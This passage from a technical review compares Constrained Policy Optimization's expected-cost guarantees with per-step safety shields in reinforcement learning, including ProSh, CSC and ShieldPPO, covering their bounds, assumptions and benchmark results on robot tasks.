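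The experiments used γ_c = 0.995, which makes the permitted excess 400Δ_b. Even if the critic were accurate to within 0.1 everywhere, the cost could exceed the budget by 40. Keeping the excess to 1 requires an error of at most 0.0025. Δ_b is hard to measure because it includes states that the agent has never visited. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues cite results showing that the error shrinks to zero under some conditions, such as exact Q-learning with enough exploration, but the critic can be far off early in training.

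Exploration noise weakens the bound further. If the agent departs from the shielded policy with probability ξ at each step, the bound grows by

ξ c_max / [(1 − γ_c)(1 − (1 − ξ)γ_c)],

where c_max is the largest cost of a single step. For c_max = 1 and ξ = 0.01, this adds about 134. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest subtracting the term from the initial budget, but with a limit of 10 that would make the budget negative. To keep the term below 1, the agent could depart from the shielded policy only about once in 40,000 steps.

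ProSh adds random noise to every action during training, so ξ = 1 in this formula, which adds 200, the largest possible discounted cost. Small disturbances probably do much less harm than that, but the theorem does not establish this.

ProSh also gives the agent less control over its budget than the 2025 shield with known dynamics. After an action, each possible next state gets a budget equal to its own estimated lowest cost plus the same spare amount, so the agent cannot save the spare budget for the state where risk would earn the most reward. This helps explain why Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove only for deterministic environments, where each action has a single outcome, that ProSh preserves the best achievable reward.

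They tested ProSh on six Safety Gymnasium tasks with three seeds each, and compared it with CPO and four other algorithms:

| Task | Cost limit | ProSh's cost during training | ProSh's reward compared with CPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 10 | Always within the limit | Higher |
| Hopper, speed limit | 10 | Always within the limit | Similar |
| Point robot, circle | 10 | Within the limit after the first few steps | Similar |
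| Car, circle | 10 | Within the limit after the first few steps | Very slightly lower |
| Point robot, goal | 5 | Average within the limit, but classed as unsafe | Lower |
| Car, goal | 5 | Average within the limit, but above it with one standard deviation added | Slightly lower |

CPO was unsafe in all six tasks, according to the paper. ProSh did much better, but the results do not fully support the claim that it was safe during training. It exceeded the limit early in both circle tasks, and in the goal tasks the average of three seeds probably hides individual runs above the limit. The reported results also include cost and reward but not Δ_b, so we cannot tell whether the theorem explains the low costs. PPO-Saute, which adds the remaining cost budget to the state and changes the reward accordingly, was the only algorithm classed as fully safe in both goal tasks, but it earned almost no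 reward in either.

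## Comparing expected-cost bounds with per-step shields

Claims about safety throughout training exist for both CPO and shields, but they bound different quantities and depend on different knowledge. This table compares CPO's Proposition 2 with three shields described above: the standard design built by solving a game, the 2025 probabilistic shield with known safety dynamics, and ProSh, which relies on a learned critic.

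| | CPO | Standard shield | Probabilistic shield | ProSh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Expected discounted cost of at most d plus the slack | No violation of the rules | Chance of ever reaching an unsafe state of at most p | Expected discounted cost of at most the budget plus 2Δ_b/(1 − γ_c) |
| Average over | All trajectories of one policy | No average, since it covers every trajectory | All trajectories of one policy | All trajectories of one policy |
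| Start of coverage | The policy that the first update produces | The first action | The first episode | The first episode, but the bound is loose until the critic is accurate |
| Knowledge needed in advance | None beyond a cost signal and a limit | Rules, and a model that covers everything the environment can do | The transition probabilities that affect safety | None beyond a cost signal and a limit |
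| Result of a failed premise | Cost can exceed the bound, but the next batch may reveal it | The shield can allow the same dangerous action again and again | The true risk can exceed p in every episode | The permitted excess grows with the critic's largest error |

The approaches differ most in what happens when their assumptions are wrong. CPO measures the cost of each policy after running it, so an unexpected excess tends to show up in the next batch, and CPO tries to correct it in the next update. A standard shield has no such feedback. If the floor is slipperier than its model assumes, the shield will keep allowing the robot to brake too late, however often the robot slides into the forbidden area. But CPO can only react to harm that has already happened, while a shield with a correct model prevents it.

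### What each promise implies about the other

If a shield forbids every costly event and its model is correct, every trajectory has zero cost, so J_C = 0 for every policy the learner produces, including the untrained one. Training therefore meets any expected-cost limit without slack. But the shield's rule has to cover everything that carries a cost. In one of the 2017 grid worlds, the rule allowed the robot to stay on a bomb for up to two consecutive steps. If each of those steps cost 1, a shielded robot could step on and off bombs for the whole episode and accumulate a large cost without breaking the rule.

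The reverse does not hold, because a positive limit on expected cost allows any event that is rare enough. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) object to summed costs because the terms can compensate for one another. Their safety function is positive only in a failure and can be negative elsewhere, so many steps far from danger could offset a crash in the same episode. Costs of 0 and 1 prevent that, but expected cost is an average over episodes, so a harmless episode can still offset a disastrous one, which is how the gambler in the introduction stayed within the limit.

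With a limit of zero the two promises coincide, but Proposition 2 does not deliver this, because it adds slack to the limit.

Suppose a catastrophic accident costs 1 and ends the episode. Each episode then has at most one accident, so the expected cost without discounting is the probability of an accident. An expected-cost limit of d = 0.001 keeps that probability at or below 1 in 1,000 per episode. A probabilistic shield with p = 0.001 limits the same probability.

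Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, call CMDP methods unsuitable for highly safety-critical tasks because these methods guarantee constraint satisfaction only in expectation. For a one-time catastrophe, this objection applies equally to CPO and a probabilistic shield. But the shield's limit holds exactly if its dynamics model is correct, while the slack in CPO's limit can be far larger than 1, the maximum probability. Discounting weakens CPO's limit further because late accidents count for little.

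Under either kind of limit, the chance of at least one accident grows with the number of episodes. At a probability of 0.001 per episode and 50 episodes per batch, as in CPO's humanoid experiment, it reaches 63% after 20 updates.

### Meeting the limit in Point-Gather

One of CPO's own experiments shows how much harm a policy can do while it satisfies the constraint. In the 15-step apple-gathering task, which Achiam and colleagues call Point-Gather, the limit is 0.1 bombs per episode. Each batch contains 50,000 steps, so it holds about

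50,000 / 15 ≈ 3,333 episodes.

With a policy exactly at the limit, the robot touches 0.1 × 3,333 ≈ 333 bombs per update. Discounting makes little difference over such short episodes. Even if the robot touched every bomb on its last step, the count could rise only to about 358.

CPO's true cost settled at the limit in this task, so the robot touched roughly 333 bombs in each later batch. It would touch about 33,000 over a hundred such updates.

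Whether this is acceptable depends on what a bomb stands for. At least 90% of episodes include no contact, which may be fine if a contact only scuffs the robot's paint. If each contact destroyed the robot, a successful CPO run would lose 333 robots per update.

A designer could lower the limit, but the batches would soon be too small to check it. Keeping the chance of touching any bomb to at most 1% over 100 updates, with 3,333 episodes per update, requires a limit of about 0.00000003 per episode. Even if a batch contained no contact, the designer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.0009, which is 30,000 times the required limit.

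A shield given the bombs' locations and an accurate model of how the robot moved could keep the count at zero from the first episode, as long as the robot could always stop or turn in time.

### The dispute over what counts as a guarantee

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, who developed ProSh, argue that trust-region methods such as CPO give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, "even late in the training". They add that the accuracy of the bounds depends heavily on the size of the trust region. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), by contrast, describes CPO as a method "with per-update safety guarantees".

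The disagreement is partly about what "safe" means. The objection is correct if a safe policy must satisfy J_C ≤ d, because even an exact CPO update can exceed d. CPO does have a guarantee if any proved limit on the new policy's cost counts as one, but that limit does not help much in practice because, at CPO's settings, the slack is usually larger than the highest cost possible in an episode.

The same objection applies to ProSh, because its theorem permits an excess. The two excesses are not directly comparable, because ProSh's depends on the critic's largest error, Δ_b, while CPO's depends on ε_C, which reflects how much an update changes the policy's behaviour in the worst state.

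It is fairer to compare the two methods when both have perfect knowledge of future costs. Δ_b is then zero, and ProSh keeps exactly to its budget. CPO still has its slack, because the states the new policy will visit remain unknown even with exact advantages. This supports the remark that, late in training, ProSh's excess can shrink towards zero as its critic improves, while CPO's updates usually keep reaching the edge of the trust region. In practice, critic errors and exploration noise leave ProSh's bound loose as well.

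The usual argument for CPO is that it needs no model of the danger. Someone has to define a cost, but recognizing harm afterwards is often much easier than predicting it. A sensor can detect that a robot has fallen even if nobody knows which movements cause falls. CPO can also respond to dangers that nobody foresaw, if the cost reflects them, whereas a standard shield protects only against those in its model.

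This is a good reply to supporters of standard shields, but not to Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, because ProSh also learns from a cost signal alone.

Some safety methods also assume that the robot can always make an emergency stop. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tested their method on a cart balancing a pole and on a drone, where doing nothing leads to failure and some states make failure unavoidable. They trained a separate safety policy in simulation and switched to it whenever learned critics estimated that the next action was too risky. CPO requires neither an emergency action nor a safety policy, but it also has no backup during an episode. If a bad action makes a drone crash unavoidable, the next update can only make the same crash less likely in future.

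### Combining action checks with a bound on each update

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, combine the two approaches. Their algorithm, CSC, checks each action before the robot takes it and limits policy changes with a CPO-style trust region. A failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, so the constraint keeps the probability of failure per episode at or below χ.

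The action check uses a safety critic, Q_C, which estimates the probability of failure after each action. Bharadhwaj and colleagues train it to overestimate this probability. Training fits the critic to observed failures, but also raises its estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. This inflates the estimates for actions that the policy is likely to choose but that are rare in the data.

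The robot samples an action from its policy and takes it only if Q_C is at most

(1 − γ)(χ − F),

where F is the failure rate in the previous round of training. Otherwise it samples again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. With χ = 0.03, γ = 0.99 and no recent failures, an action passes only if its estimated chance of failure is at most 0.0003. If the previous failure rate was above χ, the threshold is negative and no action can pass, so the robot always takes the least risky action it has sampled. This works much like CPO's recovery step, but it takes effect before the next policy update.

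Theorem 1 states that, with high probability, each new policy satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)².

The last term is CPO's slack. ζ accounts for sampling error in the measured failure rate, which CPO's theorem does not include. Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the average cost advantage. A larger Δ lowers the bound because a more pessimistic critic leaves a larger safety margin in the update's constraint.

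Pessimism could cancel the worst-case slack only if δ were hundreds of times smaller than CPO's value. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap Q_C at 1 and conclude that the best bound they can construct in advance for ε_C is 2. With that bound and CPO's values of γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the slack is about 11,000, although the probability being bounded cannot exceed 1. Cancelling this slack would require Δ to be above 56. If the estimates lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities do, Δ cannot exceed 2, so δ would have to be below about 0.000013.

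The proof also assumes that every action the robot takes has passed the threshold, so it does not cover the algorithm's rule that lets the robot take the least risky action when none passes. That rule may apply often in early training, when the critic's estimates are still unreliable.

The experiments support the method better than the theorem does. The failure rate generally fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Setting χ to zero still led to quite a few failures, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to critic errors early in training. They also point out that an agent cannot avoid every failure if it starts without knowledge of the danger and learns about it only from failures.

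Bharadhwaj and colleagues also analyse a version in which the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far. For finitely many states and actions, their bound on total failures grows with the square root of the length of training. Training four times as long therefore doubles the bound, whereas under a constant limit like the one in Point-Gather, the permitted total would quadruple.

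### Direct comparisons with CPO

Several experiments have compared CPO with a shield or another action filter. How fair these comparisons are depends on what the filter receives in advance.

CSC received no model of the environment, so its comparison with CPO is relatively even. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used five simulated tasks, including a robot arm pushing an upright block without toppling it and a four-legged robot walking without falling. With χ = 0.03 and four runs per task, CSC had far fewer failures during training than CPO and earned comparable or higher reward. CPO's failure rate also came close to zero, but much later than CSC's. Action checks can help early because they take effect within an episode, whereas CPO changes the policy only at the next update.

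Goodall and Belardinelli gave their shield more to start with: a simple backup controller and a region in which that controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. Before each step, the shield predicts what would happen if the robot took the learner's action and then switched to the backup controller. It allows the action only if the robot would very probably get back to the safe region without an accident. The shield makes these predictions with Gaussian processes, statistical models that also estimate their own uncertainty, and trains them on the robot's experience.

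They compared the shield with CPO on ten tasks, with five runs each. These are six of the results at the end of training:

| Task | Shield's return | Shield's safety probability | CPO's return | CPO's safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 200 | 1.000 | 200 | 1.000 |
| Balance the pole at a target speed | 30.7 | 1.000 | 152 | 0.980 |
| Drive a car up a mountain | 91.3 | 1.000 | −30.4 | 0.995 |
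| Avoid an obstacle, second version | 22.9 | 1.000 | 15.3 | 0.939 |
| Reach a target under a speed limit | 23.0 | 1.000 | 22.9 | 0.974 |
| One-legged hopping robot | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1,005 | 0.976 |

CPO's safety probability ranged from 0.90 to 1.00 over the ten tasks. The shielded robots were at least as safe in every task, with a safety probability of 1.00, but they sometimes received much less reward. These figures do not show whether CPO met its constraint, because a safety probability of 0.98 satisfies a limit of 5% on accidents but violates a limit of 1%.

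Goodall and Belardinelli report violations with the shield early in training, before the prediction model was accurate enough. They also acknowledge that the comparison is not directly fair, since CPO had no backup controller.

The hopping robot result provides little evidence about safe learning, because the shield overrode the learner at every step and the backup controller earned the whole return of 1,000 by keeping the robot upright. The theorem's guarantee is also weaker than the measured result. It allows a risk of 0.0001 at each of 1,000 steps, so it guarantees only that at least 90% of episodes are safe. CPO's policies were safe in 97.6% of episodes without any such guarantee.

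The two sets of tests by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point to opposite weaknesses in CPO. Compared with the 2025 probabilistic shield, CPO seemed to learn the constraint correctly but failed to earn a good reward in some tasks. Compared with ProSh, its reward was mostly competitive but its cost exceeded the limit.

The much stricter limits in the first set of tests may explain part of the difference. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that CPO converges slowly when the safety requirement is very strict, which would fit the earlier point about frequent recovery steps. Errors in OmniSafe's CPO code could also have affected both sets of results.

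Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, tested a much simpler shield. Their algorithm, ShieldPPO, keeps a table of every catastrophic state-action pair the agent has experienced and prevents the agent from repeating any of them. The shield therefore blocks each mistake only after the agent has made it once. Shperberg and colleagues argue that expected-cost methods do not solve the problem of repeated mistakes, because the cost limit either allows repetition or is so strict that the agent earns little reward, for example because it stands still.

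Their test used a grid in which some episodes had lava on the floor. The agent could not see the lava and received only a code for the current layout. ShieldPPO consistently found the best policy and never repeated a mistake. Every other method repeated one within the first 200 episodes, and CPO converged more slowly to a good but not optimal policy. In a harder version with three possible goals, ShieldPPO found the best policy after about 30,000 steps on average, while CPO and the other methods learned not to move.

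The grid strongly favours a lookup table because Shperberg and colleagues designed it so that learning from one mistake would not help avoid another. Real dangers often resemble each other, and a robot with continuous sensor readings almost never returns to exactly the same state. ShieldPPO also needs to know which action caused each catastrophe, which can be difficult to determine if the action came many steps earlier.

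In the newest study of learned shields, Ascari and colleagues used a Lagrangian method as their expected-cost baseline and did not include CPO, so their results do not show how a trust-region method would compare.

### Frequent small harms and rare irreversible ones

An expected-cost limit suits harm that is frequent, small and roughly additive, such as wear on a motor or brief speeding. Such harm happens often enough for good and bad episodes to balance out, so the average is a good guide to the total. The average can also be estimated from a batch. If the 333 contacts in Point-Gather happen independently, the measured cost has a standard error of about 0.0055, or around 5% of the limit. Forbidding all such harm would often make the task impossible.

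Rare accidents are harder for CPO to control because most batches contain none. Suppose the limit is one accident in 1,000 episodes and each batch contains 50 episodes. If the policy is exactly at the limit, about 95% of its batches contain no accident, while a single accident gives a measured rate of 20 times the limit. The update doesn't respond to the policy's actual risk in either case.

For a rare and irreversible harm, such as a collision with a person, a per-step shield is the better choice if its designer can describe the danger reliably. The description can leave out most of the task. For the workshop robot, it must cover how quickly the robot can stop and where people might be, but it can omit the delivery route. If some risk is unavoidable, a probabilistic shield can replace the standard one.

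The hardest case is an irreversible harm that nobody can model. A learned shield needs examples of the harm, and CPO needs the harm's cost to appear in its batches, so either method would have to cause accidents before it could learn to prevent them. The obvious alternative is to train in simulation, but the simulator may leave out the same danger that the designer's model would have.

ShieldPPO may offer a compromise for large fleets, where an accident may be irreversible for one robot but tolerable for the fleet as a whole. When ten agents shared one table of mistakes, they found the best policy about ten times faster than with separate tables and made fewer mistakes as a group. Shperberg and colleagues suggest that experts could identify the action that caused each accident, as investigators already do in aviation.

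Many tasks involve both kinds of harm, and a designer can use both methods. A shield could keep the workshop robot away from people while CPO limits the wear on its motors. Proposition 2 still applies to this combination if the shield never changes, because the shield is then effectively part of the environment. The learner proposes an action, and the world responds to whatever action the shield lets through. The state must include any information the shield stores, such as the time since a valve last changed.

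This argument fails if the shield changes between updates. The old batch was collected under the old shield, but the new policy will run under a different one, and CPO's bound does not cover that difference. The problem affects CSC, whose critic and threshold both change during training. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* avoids it by using the two methods at different times. During training, a penalty discourages the controller from violating a stability condition. After training, a filter corrects any action that would violate it. This order suits systems that learn in simulation, because the strict check is in place once mistakes have real consequences.
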